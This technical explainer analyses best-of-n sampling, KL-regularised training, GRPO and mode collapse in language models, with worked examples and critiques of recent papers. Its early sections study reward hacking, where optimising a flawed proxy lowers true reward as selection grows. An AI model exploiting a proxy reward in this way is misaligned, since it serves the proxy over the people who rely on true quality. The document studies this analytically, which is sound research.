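Best-of-n meets both conditions. Increasing n to m multiplies the weight at rank u by (m/n)·u^(m−n), which rises with u. The rate in the second condition, 1/n + ln u, also rises with u. By the theorem, the mean of any bounded true reward therefore either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once.

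This is too general. Take r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰, which lies between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, the average of u^k is n/(n + k), so the mean true reward is

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + 0.5n/(n + 100)

It rises from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.31 at n = 50, and climbs back to 0.46 at n = 1,000. The published proof uses a result about averages of a fixed function, but the function in this proof changes with n.

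The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if r(u) itself turns at most once. Suppose r rises up to rank c and falls after it. Integration by parts shows that the mean true reward changes with n at the rate

∫ r′(u)·(−ln u)·u^n du

Dividing this by c^n doesn't change its sign, and replaces u^n with (u/c)^n. As n grows, (u/c)^n shrinks for u < c, where r′ is positive, and grows for u > c, where r′ is negative. The divided rate can therefore only decrease, so once it is negative it stays negative. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a reward that falls and then rises.

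With this restriction, the four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues describe are:

| True reward as proxy rank rises | Mean true reward as n rises | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Rises throughout | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises | Reward grokking |
| Falls throughout | Falls throughout | Immediate decline |

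In the two middle rows, the turning point may come too early for a developer to see. Best-of-2 improves the mean true reward only if true reward and proxy rank are positively correlated. For example, if true reward rises steadily to a peak at proxy rank 0.4 and then falls steadily back to its starting value, even best-of-2 lowers the mean true reward.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point. It converts proxy scores to ranks and solves

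∫ r(u)·(1 + n ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

for n. To estimate r(u), it needs true scores for a sample of answers, which could come from a reward model that is too expensive to run every time. The algorithm also tunes soft best-of-n, which picks among the n samples at random with a bias towards high scores, and Best-of-Poisson, which draws n at random.

One test used 60,000 generated answers to a single prompt and a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among the top scorers, where the relationship was reversed. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 upwards. A developer could also get some of that advantage by using ordinary best-of-n with a smaller n.

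A more realistic test used small proxies, with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. The test covered 800 prompts, with 12,600 scored answers to each. When the gold score rose and then fell as n increased, tuning n found the peak, and tuned soft best-of-n reached the same peak without the later decline. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was no selection.

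### Whether best-of-n is the best choice

Tuning n may not be enough. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n with the best that any method could guarantee. It treats the reward model as a fixed function whose mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs is ε².

Best-of-n never makes an output more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error of the outputs it returns is at most nε², and their average error is at most ε√n. This is the cost of a larger n. The benefit is a better chance of sampling a good answer. Compared with some ideal policy, the shortfall from not having sampled a good enough answer shrinks roughly as C/n, where C is the average selection weight of the ideal policy's outputs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total shortfall is at most

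C/n + ε√n

The shortfall is smallest when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), where it is proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n can do no better in the worst case, whereas another method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If the reward model's error fell by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee for best-of-n would improve by only a factor of 100. The gap between the two methods closes if no output of the ideal policy has a very large weight.

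An alternative to best-of-n gives each output a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below λ. This is roulette-wheel selection with scores measured from λ instead of zero, and the algorithm sets λ so that the weights average 1. β separately controls how strongly the method selects, so drawing more samples doesn't increase the pressure on the reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of the new method did not fall.

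*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* disputes the choice of measures. It measures success by the win rate against the reference policy, and a reward model's error by how often it ranks two random outputs in the wrong order. By these measures, well-tuned best-of-n is optimal, and the roulette-like method can be arbitrarily worse than an alternative the paper proposes. The paper also points out that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, tuned best-of-n mostly did better, either by performing better or by needing fewer samples. Both papers agree that too large an n does harm.

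### When diversity and quality start to fall

Total variation distance and KL divergence rise from n = 2 onwards, and so does expected D when a developer runs tournaments on a fixed pool. True reward may not start to fall until much later. With the quirk that affects one answer in 1,000, true reward peaks at about n = 130, where the KL divergence is 3.9 nats and the total variation distance is 0.96 of a possible 1. Nearly all the movement away from the reference policy, measured by total variation, therefore happens while the answers are still improving.

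The distance moved is also a poor measure of the harm done. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the proxy mistakenly scores 1 instead of 0. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 moves the distribution by 0.280 nats and makes the overrated output less common, so the average overestimate falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 moves it by only 0.013 nats but makes the overrated output more common, raising the average overestimate to 0.40.

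If the proxy's errors span a range of width W, selection can change the average error by at most W times the total variation distance, or 0.25W for best-of-2 and 0.78W for best-of-16. Wahi gives a looser bound, W√(KL/2), that needs only the KL divergence.

Output entropy changes differently from either distance. In another of Wahi's examples, a model has five possible outputs with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005. Their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, but the proxy ranks rarer outputs higher. The true reward peaks at n = 8. The table adds the entropy and the distances, calculated from the same probabilities.

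| n | Mean true reward | Entropy (nats) | KL (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 1.68 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 2.95 | 0.89 |

Entropy is highest at n = 2 and drops below its original level at n = 7, just before quality peaks. The closeness of these two points is a coincidence. Wahi also tried a proxy that gives its highest score to the most common output, which is worthless. Quality and entropy then both fall immediately, with best-of-2 lowering the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18 and the entropy from 1.14 to 0.74 nats.

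Entropy can rise while quality falls. In the earlier flower example, best-of-2 raised the entropy when the reward model ranked "rose" last. If "rose" is the best answer, the extra variety comes from replacing it with worse answers.

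## Soft best-of-n and the KL-regularised optimum

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs from the reference policy, as best-of-n does, but then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the output's proxy reward. This is roulette-wheel selection with exponential scaling, applied once to a pool of n samples. The optimum of training on a reward with a KL penalty applies the same scaling to every output the reference policy can produce, weighting each by its probability under that policy.

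### The optimum is a full-sized wheel

The usual training objective for a new output distribution q is its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy p:

J(q) = E_q[r] − β·KL(q‖p)

Let p_β be the exponential tilting of p, so that p_β(y) = p(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β ln(p_β/p) + β ln Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms in p cancel:

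J(q) = β ln Z − β·KL(q‖p_β)

The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p_β. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique optimum, and the penalty has the same β as the roulette wheel. This result is well known, and Dymetman (2026) gives a similar short proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. If the model can't represent p_β, maximising J means finding the distribution q that it can represent with the smallest KL(q‖p_β).

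Sampling from p_β directly is impractical, because a language model has far too many possible outputs to add up their slices. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, proposed soft best-of-n as an approximation that needs only samples and their scores. They calculated its exact output distribution, which in terms of selection weights is

w(y) = E[e^(r(y)/β) / (average of e^(r/β) over the pool)]

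where the pool contains y and n − 1 random samples. The full wheel has the same formula, except that the average is over the whole reference policy. In a small pool, a high-scoring output raises the average it is divided by, which holds its weight down. The pool average is always at least e^(r(y)/β)/n, so no weight can exceed n, the same limit as for best-of-n.

### Five present ideas on three wheels

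The next table applies each method to the five present ideas, which the reference policy produces equally often. The figures follow from the formulas above, with β = 1 and n = 4.

| Idea | Score | Reference | Full wheel | Soft best-of-4 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kite | 1 | 0.200 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| A chess set | 2 | 0.200 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| A football | 3 | 0.200 | 0.086 | 0.155 | 0.104 |
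| A book token | 4 | 0.200 | 0.234 | 0.288 | 0.280 |
| A bookshop voucher | 5 | 0.200 | 0.636 | 0.456 | 0.590 |
| Mean score | | 3.00 | 4.45 | 4.07 | 4.43 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.61 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The full wheel and best-of-4 have almost the same mean and entropy, as we would expect from evenly spread scores. They differ mostly on low-scoring outputs, where the full wheel picks the kite seven times as often as best-of-4 does.

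Soft best-of-4 keeps more entropy but gains less reward, mostly because its selection is weaker. A full wheel with β ≈ 1.6 would also have a mean of 4.07 and an entropy of 1.30, so using a small pool has much the same effect as raising β.

Lowering β only partly compensates for a small pool. At β = 0.25, the full wheel picks the voucher 98% of the time and its entropy is 0.09 nats. Soft best-of-4 picks the voucher 58% of the time, and can't exceed 59% at any β because 41% of pools of four contain no voucher. As β approaches zero, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n, while the full wheel approaches always returning the top-scoring output.

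### How large the pool has to be

Verdun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of the full wheel from soft best-of-n is at most

ln(1 + C²/n)

where C is the standard deviation of e^(r/β) divided by its mean. The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. For the five ideas at β = 1, C² is 1.34, so the bound for n = 4 is 0.29 nats. The actual divergence is 0.08.

C grows very quickly as β falls. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is at most about sinh²(1/(2β))/n. This guarantees a gap below 0.01 nats with 28 samples at β = 1, but only with about 550,000 samples at β = 0.1.

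Verdun and colleagues also state, with a two-output example, that the 1/n rate cannot be improved in general, which seems to be a mistake. With two equally likely outputs, rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 1, the divergence is 0.111 nats for n = 1, 0.030 for n = 2 and 0.007 for n = 4. Each doubling of the pool cuts it by a factor of about four, so it shrinks like 1/n². This happens because the pool average is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors largely cancel over many pools, leaving an error of order 1/n in each probability. KL divergence depends on the square of that error. The upper bound still holds, but it is loose for large pools.

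### Selecting unfinished answers

Selecting before the answers are complete can also reduce the number of samples needed. Verdun and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which an answer consists of m independent steps and its reward is the average of the steps' rewards. In this case, tilting each step separately gives exactly the same distribution as tilting the whole answer, once β is rescaled, but needs far fewer samples.

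Suppose an answer has 100 steps, each right half the time, and a developer wants at least 75 of them to be right. About one complete answer in 3.5 million is that good, so best-of-n would need millions of samples. Choosing the better of two candidates at every step gets 75 steps right on average and requires only 200 candidate steps. Real text is harder to select this way because its steps depend on one another and a reward model may score an unfinished answer inaccurately.

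Particle-based methods such as Puri and colleagues' Rollout Roulette select in this way, keeping n unfinished answers, or particles, at once. Verdun and colleagues distinguish this from repeating soft best-of-n at each step, which would keep one unfinished answer and generate n continuations of it. After the first selection, all later candidates would therefore share the same opening. Rollout Roulette instead draws n times from its particles, with replacement, and continues all n picks.

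Repeated resampling still loses openings over time. With 16 particles and equal scores, two picks copy the same particle with probability 1/16, so the chance that two particles share an ancestor after ten rounds is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or 48%. Unequal scores raise this chance because they lower the effective sample size, and the probability of copying the same particle is 1 divided by that size. If the effective sample size is 8 in every round, and later scores don't depend on ancestry, the chance rises to 74%.

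Shared ancestry matters most when the opening determines how the problem is solved. Two answers with the same first line of algebra can still end differently, but neither can become the geometric proof whose opening the algorithm discarded in the first round.

### Best-of-Poisson

A tournament of random size can also imitate a roulette wheel. Khalaf and colleagues proposed Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one sample, and returns the best of that many outputs.

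The winner ranks at or below u only if the guaranteed sample and all the extra ones do. The guaranteed sample does so with probability u, and the extra ones with probability e^(−μ(1−u)), averaged over how many there are. The slope of the product is the selection weight:

w(u) = (1 + μu)·e^(μ(u−1))

When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the full wheel weights an output with score u in proportion to e^(u/β). Best-of-Poisson's weight is also an exponential in u, multiplied by a factor that changes much more slowly. When Khalaf and colleagues matched the two methods' mean rewards, they found numerically that Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference policy exceeded the wheel's by at most 0.007 nats.

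An ordinary tournament is already close to the roulette wheel in this case. The same comparison gives a gap of 0.021 nats for n = 2, 0.023 for n = 3 and 0.015 for n = 5, so randomising n removes most of a small difference. Randomising n also lets developers vary μ continuously, since it need not be a whole number.

The close match depends on evenly spread scores. Khalaf and colleagues justify this by converting scores to ranks, but a wheel on the ranks is a different selection rule from a wheel on the original scores. Best-of-Poisson uses only ranks and never gives an output a weight above μ + 1. When scores are normally distributed, Best-of-Poisson with an average of ten samples has a KL divergence about 0.18 nats above that of a wheel with the same gain. For a fixed tournament of ten, the difference is 0.22 nats. Best-of-Poisson is therefore a good substitute for the KL-regularised optimum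 only when the reward has no long upper tail.

### Whether the KL penalty protects diversity

Many developers rely on the KL penalty to prevent mode collapse, in which a trained model produces only one or a few kinds of answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that it does. If the set of possible outputs is finite and the reference policy gives each of them some probability, the optimum does too, because it multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, which is never zero. The paper concludes that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

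The guarantee is mathematically correct but very weak. With rewards between 0 and 1, it ensures only that no output's weight falls below e^(−1/β). At β = 0.001, that bound is e^(−1000), and a user would never see an output with that weight.

The penalty favours diversity to some extent. Because entropy equals average surprise minus KL divergence, each nat of entropy is worth β units of reward in the objective. At β = 0.001, a gain of 0.05 in average reward would offset a loss of 50 nats of entropy, if the average surprise stayed the same.

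GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings make the optimum itself concentrated. They compare two outputs using the ratio of their probabilities, in which Z cancels:

p_β(y₁)/p_β(y₂) = [p(y₁)/p(y₂)]·e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If the reference policy produces two outputs equally often, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-scoring one e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely under the KL-regularised optimum. The reward model may have no basis for such a small difference, yet a perfectly trained policy would almost always return the highest-scoring output. This happens only when rewards vary among good answers and β is small compared with the differences.

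If two answers have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their ratio stays as it was in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of collapse, since a correct but rare answer stays rare relative to a common one. They call an optimum diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. An optimum that keeps two equally rewarded methods at 1,000 to 1 fails this standard, although the reward did not make the reference policy's imbalance any worse.

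When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which output is more common. In one of their simulations, the reference policy produced an answer with reward 0.75 about 6.7 times as often as one with reward 1. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.132. Consistent with this, the trained policy favoured the lower-reward answer at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward one at β = 0.10.

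GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with both answers equally correct. Across a range of β values, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The optimum would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, some of the collapse must come from the training process rather than the optimum.

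Their remedy replaces the reward of every answer y above a quality threshold with r(z) + β ln(p(z)/p(y)), where the anchor z is a common good answer. The extra reward for rarity exactly cancels the reference policy's preference, so the new optimum makes all the good answers equally likely. In the test with 1s and 2s, many runs learned to produce the two about equally often.

On open-ended chat prompts, the better of two versions produced an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 and 3.88 for two standard training methods. It also had a higher reward on the test prompts, according to a reward model not used in training. But its score on a diversity measure based on the meaning of the texts was about the same as under standard training (0.193, compared with 0.193 and 0.192) and below the original model's 0.220.

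The remedy has a drawback when the reward is a flawed proxy. A very rare output that the reward model wrongly scores highly would become as likely as the anchor, because its low probability under the reference policy would no longer make it unlikely to be sampled.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and limited models

Dymetman studies rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a KL penalty, the objective has no unique optimum, because a model that repeats one right answer scores as well as one that gives many. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimum is unique. As β approaches zero, this optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to right answers, which keeps their original proportions. A small β therefore doesn't make the optimum collapse onto a few right answers, although training may not reach that optimum.

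The β required for a given success rate depends on how often the reference policy is right. The optimum is right 90% of the time at β = 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and at β = 0.45 if it is right half the time.

Dymetman argues that real models often can't represent the optimum. A model that writes one token at a time can easily memorise a single right answer, but to reproduce all the right answers in their original proportions, it has to coordinate its choices at every point where the answers diverge. When β is small, a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs a large loss of diversity. Suppose one model always gives the same right answer, at a KL divergence of 50 nats, and another gives varied answers that are right 94% of the time, at 2 nats. With β = 0.001, the repetitive model scores 1 − 0.050 = 0.950 and the varied one 0.940 − 0.002 = 0.938.

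Dymetman presents this as a qualitative argument, not a theorem, and illustrates it with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model generates the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't directly match it to the first. Dymetman trained the model by gradient ascent, starting from a reference policy that was correct about 35% of the time.

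| Distribution | Entropy (nats) | Main sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy restricted to right answers | 2.0 | All nine |
| Trained model, β = 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 |
| Trained model, β = 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| Trained model, β = 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| Trained model, β = 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The model's limitations explain the fall from nine sequences to three, but not the fall from three to one. If such a model is always right, the middle symbol must determine the last symbol, and therefore the first as well, so the model can produce at most three different sequences, one for each middle symbol. It can produce those three in any proportions, and spreading its output over them gives a lower KL divergence than always returning 000. The objective is therefore higher for three sequences than for one at every positive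 β, and the model fell to one because gradient ascent did not find the optimum.

Another of Dymetman's tests supports this explanation. A model that could represent the optimum exactly also collapsed when trained from the reference policy with a small β. Starting instead from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not remove, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) still target the reference policy restricted to right answers, but change how they measure the model's distance from it. KL(q‖p_β) adds little penalty when the model omits some of the right answers. Measures closer to the reverse KL, which averages over the target's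 outputs, penalise every omission heavily. According to Dymetman, a co-author, moving towards such measures increased diversity but reduced accuracy somewhat.

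## Policy-gradient training on a reward

Dymetman's models missed their optimum because of the route that training took. That route, a policy gradient, is also how developers usually train a language model on a reward. It changes the model in many small steps, each of which works as follows:

1. The model samples several answers to a prompt.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker scores them.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average score from each answer's score. The difference is the answer's advantage.
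4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

The adjusted model then writes the next batch, so each step selects from a distribution that earlier steps have already changed.

### Natural and ordinary gradients

To calculate the combined effect of the training steps, suppose the model has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for every output, and each output's probability p is proportional to the exponential of its logit. This is an idealisation, because real models share parameters between outputs. Let r be an output's reward, a its advantage, and τ the amount of training (the learning rate times the number of steps).

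A natural gradient measures each step by how far it moves the output distribution. It raises each logit at a rate equal to the output's advantage, so for any two outputs i and j

d/dτ ln(p_i/p_j) = r_i − r_j

After training for time τ, each output's share is its original share times e^(τr), rescaled so that the shares sum to 1. This is exponentially scaled roulette-wheel selection with β = 1/τ, split into many small steps.

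An ordinary gradient has an extra factor, because the model gets feedback on an output only when it samples it. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu derive the rule

d/dτ ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

If two outputs have the same positive advantage, the more common one now gains faster.

In this example, three outputs have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The table shows the probabilities of the two correct outputs as the probability of the wrong one falls to zero.

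| Wrong output | Natural: common / rare right output | Ordinary: common / rare right output | τ, natural | τ, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.600 / 0.200 | 0.600 / 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.675 / 0.225 | 0.717 / 0.183 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.743 / 0.248 | 0.903 / 0.087 | 3.2 | 57 |
| 0.001 | 0.749 / 0.250 | 0.968 / 0.031 | 5.5 | 530 |

The natural gradient keeps the ratio of the common right output to the rare one at three to one throughout training, as any roulette wheel with exponential weights would. Under the ordinary gradient, the rare right output falls from 20% to 3%, even though no output has a higher reward.

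### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha and colleagues argue that maximising average reward makes collapse onto one output inevitable, even among outputs with equal rewards. For the example above, they are right about the destination. Let d be the difference between the two right outputs' shares, divided by their sum. Eliminating τ from the equations gives

d³/(1 − d²)² = (right share/wrong share)/18

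As the wrong share approaches zero, the right-hand side grows without limit. This forces d towards 1, and the common output takes everything.

But the collapse is slow. According to the paper's abstract, the ratio between outputs should grow exponentially, but here it grows roughly as the square root of τ. It reaches 31 to 1 when one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Reaching about 1,000 to 1 would take roughly a thousand times as much training, by which time only one answer in a million would be wrong. Also according to the abstract, the logarithm of the ratio changes in line with the difference in reward. This is the natural-gradient rule, under which the ratio between equally good outputs never changes.

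According to the paper, the starting values of p·a decide which output wins. This can't happen with only two outputs, because their values of p·a sum to zero and the better output always has the positive one. The better output therefore gains however rare it is, though it may gain very slowly. If an output with reward 1 starts at 1% probability and one with reward 0.9 starts at 99%, the ordinary gradient initially changes their ratio about 50 times more slowly than the natural gradient. A developer who stopped training early would see the common output apparently winning.

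If all outputs have the same reward, every advantage is zero and neither gradient changes the policy. The paper's argument that the more likely of two outputs with equal reward gets a larger update holds only while some output with a lower reward keeps their advantages positive.

A KL penalty changes the result too. The paper's equation applies only when the objective is average reward alone. With any positive penalty weight, exact gradient steps lead to the KL-regularised optimum, which keeps the two right outputs at three to one.

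These results assume exact gradients, but real training estimates the gradient from samples. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that sampling alone can reduce diversity. The algorithm it studies gives a reward of 1 to each correct path through a network and 0 to each wrong one, without subtracting the average reward. Once every path is correct, the updates cancel on average, but each update still favours whichever path the model sampled. The expected KL divergence from an even spread over the correct choices therefore never falls. Random selection likewise reduces diversity in an evolutionary population whose candidates all have equal scores.

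Wang and colleagues confirmed this with a one-layer model that learned to find routes in a random network of 100 nodes. It reached 100% accuracy on its training problems and stayed there, while the number of different correct routes in 100 samples kept falling. By the end, the model produced only one route for each pair of endpoints. Test accuracy also fell once diversity was gone. A KL penalty preserved much of the diversity but limited training accuracy.

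Subtracting the average score would stop this drift once all the sampled answers were right, because every advantage would then be zero, but the drift would continue while some answers were still wrong.

### GRPO and the spread of the scores

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and sets each answer's advantage to

(score − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

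Without the division by σ, the standard deviation of the scores, a small natural-gradient step with learning rate η raises the mean score by ησ², so its selection intensity is ησ. With the division, the intensity is η, whatever the value of σ. GRPO thus fixes the selection pressure relative to the spread of the scores, as sigma scaling does for a roulette wheel. In practice, GRPO follows ordinary gradients and limits the size of each update, so the intensity per step is only roughly constant.

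GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so multiplying all the rewards by ten changes nothing, the same benefit as in evolutionary algorithms. But if half the answers in a group score 0.50 and the other half 0.51, GRPO pushes them apart as hard as if they had scored 0 and 1. Plain policy-gradient training would weaken as the scores converged, but GRPO keeps selecting on differences that may be only noise in the reward model.

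With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If seven are right, each has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. If all eight have the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this property in *PrAg-PO* when they train one model on many prompt formats. For formats with no layout rules, they give every answer a layout reward of 1, which the normalisation cancels.

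Dividing rewards by σ also weakens any KL penalty when scores are close together, because it has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying β by σ. If a prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a penalty of β = 0.001 acts like β = 0.0001 on the original rewards.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *ARMOR* how much protection the KL penalty gives. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, until its score on a held-out competition peaked. They then continued training with KL penalties that tied the model to this peak version. Penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall in the held-out score. A penalty of 1 prevented it but also stopped further progress.

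A larger β greatly reduced the KL divergence used in the penalty, which averages over the trained model's answers. It had much less effect on the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the peak version's answers and is large when the trained model seldom gives answers that the peak version gave often. This is consistent with a loss of variety, although Huang, Wu and colleagues measured only accuracy and divergence, not the number of different solutions.

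### Dividing the reward by frequency

To stop common outputs from gaining faster, Sinha and colleagues divide each output's reward by its current probability. The probability of sampling an output then cancels the division, and its logit changes at the rate

r_i − p_i·R

where R is the sum of the rewards over all possible outputs. The logits stop moving when p_i = r_i/R, so each output's share is proportional to its reward. In the three-output example, the right answers end up at 50% each.

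This is the plain roulette wheel, applied to a population that contains every possible output once, so adding a constant to every reward changes the result. Adding 10 to the three rewards would change the final shares from 50%, 50% and 0% to about 34%, 34% and 31%. The problem is worse when there are many possible outputs. If three right answers had a reward of 1 and a million wrong ones had a reward of 0.001, the model would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

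To use the method with GRPO, Sinha and colleagues estimate each output's probability from how often it appears in its group. They have to decide which texts count as the same output, because if every answer in a group counts as different, all the frequencies are equal and the correction does nothing. This is easy in their tasks, since a program can check whether two answers describe the same graph or molecule.

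The next table compares the correction with a standard method in three kinds of experiment. The grid has several equally good destinations, and the measure is the distance from reward-proportional shares, so lower is better. HypoSpace is a set of puzzles with many valid answers, and the measure is the share of those answers that a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model found. For the molecules, the measure is the number of different molecules that scored above a threshold.

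| Experiment | Standard method | Reward divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, two dimensions | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Grid, four dimensions | 0.00052 | 0.00037 |
| HypoSpace: causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| HypoSpace: 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| HypoSpace: logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |
| Molecules, any synthesis route, score above 0.80 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| Molecules, any synthesis route, score above 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 |
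| Molecules, amide-type reactions only, above 0.80 | 1 | 1,478 |
| Molecules, amide-type reactions only, above 0.85 | 0 | 20 |

The standard method on both the grid and HypoSpace was GRPO, with an entropy bonus on the grid and a KL penalty on HypoSpace. Neither addition was enough to keep coverage wide in these tests.

The HypoSpace gains are large but depend on the settings. On the causal graphs, the corrected method found between 17.6% and 43.9% of the valid answers across 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency. The table shows the best result, but even the worst was better than GRPO's.

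The molecule results are weaker evidence for the correction itself. The standard method there was REINVENT, an established drug-design system, and Sinha and colleagues replaced its whole learning rule. They did not run plain GRPO for comparison, so it is unclear how much dividing by frequency contributed.

### How fast entropy falls

Under a natural gradient, each output's share changes at the rate p·a. Output entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, so it changes at the rate −Σ p·a·(ln p + 1). The advantages average zero, which removes the 1 and leaves

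dH/dτ = −Cov(ln p, a)

Entropy falls if likely outputs tend to have high advantages and rises if unlikely ones do. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 in the three-output example, entropy starts to fall at 0.13 nats per unit of τ. If one of the two rare outputs has a reward of 1 and the other two outputs have 0, entropy starts to rise at the same rate. The rewards have the same standard deviation in both cases and the mean reward rises equally fast, so equal selection intensity can go with opposite changes in diversity.

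*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives e^(−H) as the exact threshold for a single token (a word or part of a word), where H is the entropy. Rewarding a token lowers entropy if its probability is above this threshold and raises it if its probability is below. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.39.

The covariance also grows during training, because training itself makes high-reward outputs likely. For normally distributed rewards that are linearly related to log-probability, adding up the changes gives

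change in entropy = −ρ·s·I − I²/2

Here I is the total selection intensity so far, s is the standard deviation of the original log-probabilities, and ρ is their correlation with the reward. The first term is the change in average surprise, which depends on the direction of the reward. The second term is the KL divergence, which depends only on intensity.

Suppose s is 15 nats, as in the earlier best-of-16 example, and training raises the mean reward by one standard deviation. If ρ = 0.1, entropy falls by 2.0 nats, of which 1.5 come from the direction term. If ρ = −0.1, entropy rises by 1.0 nat. The direction and intensity terms are equal in size at I = 3, so the intensity term is larger only when selection is much stronger than in this example.

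In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and programming problems whose answers a program could check. They used no KL penalty and measured the models' average entropy per token. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Average entropy per token doesn't show how many different solutions remained.

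Accuracy closely followed the curve −a·e^H + b, where H is entropy and the constants a and b were fitted to each run. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models gained accuracy by losing entropy, and that accuracy would stop improving once entropy reached zero. The close fit is weak evidence that one caused the other, because accuracy rose and entropy fell steadily throughout training. Cui and colleagues also say that work with other models and data has found different patterns.

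For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared the fall in entropy with Cov(ln p, p·a), the covariance that should drive it under an ordinary gradient. The two curves had similar shapes. The covariance was positive throughout and largest early on, before training had much time to create it, which suggests that right answers were already among the model's more likely ones. Training with a perfectly accurate checker can therefore reduce entropy quickly, because the model's first guesses are often good.

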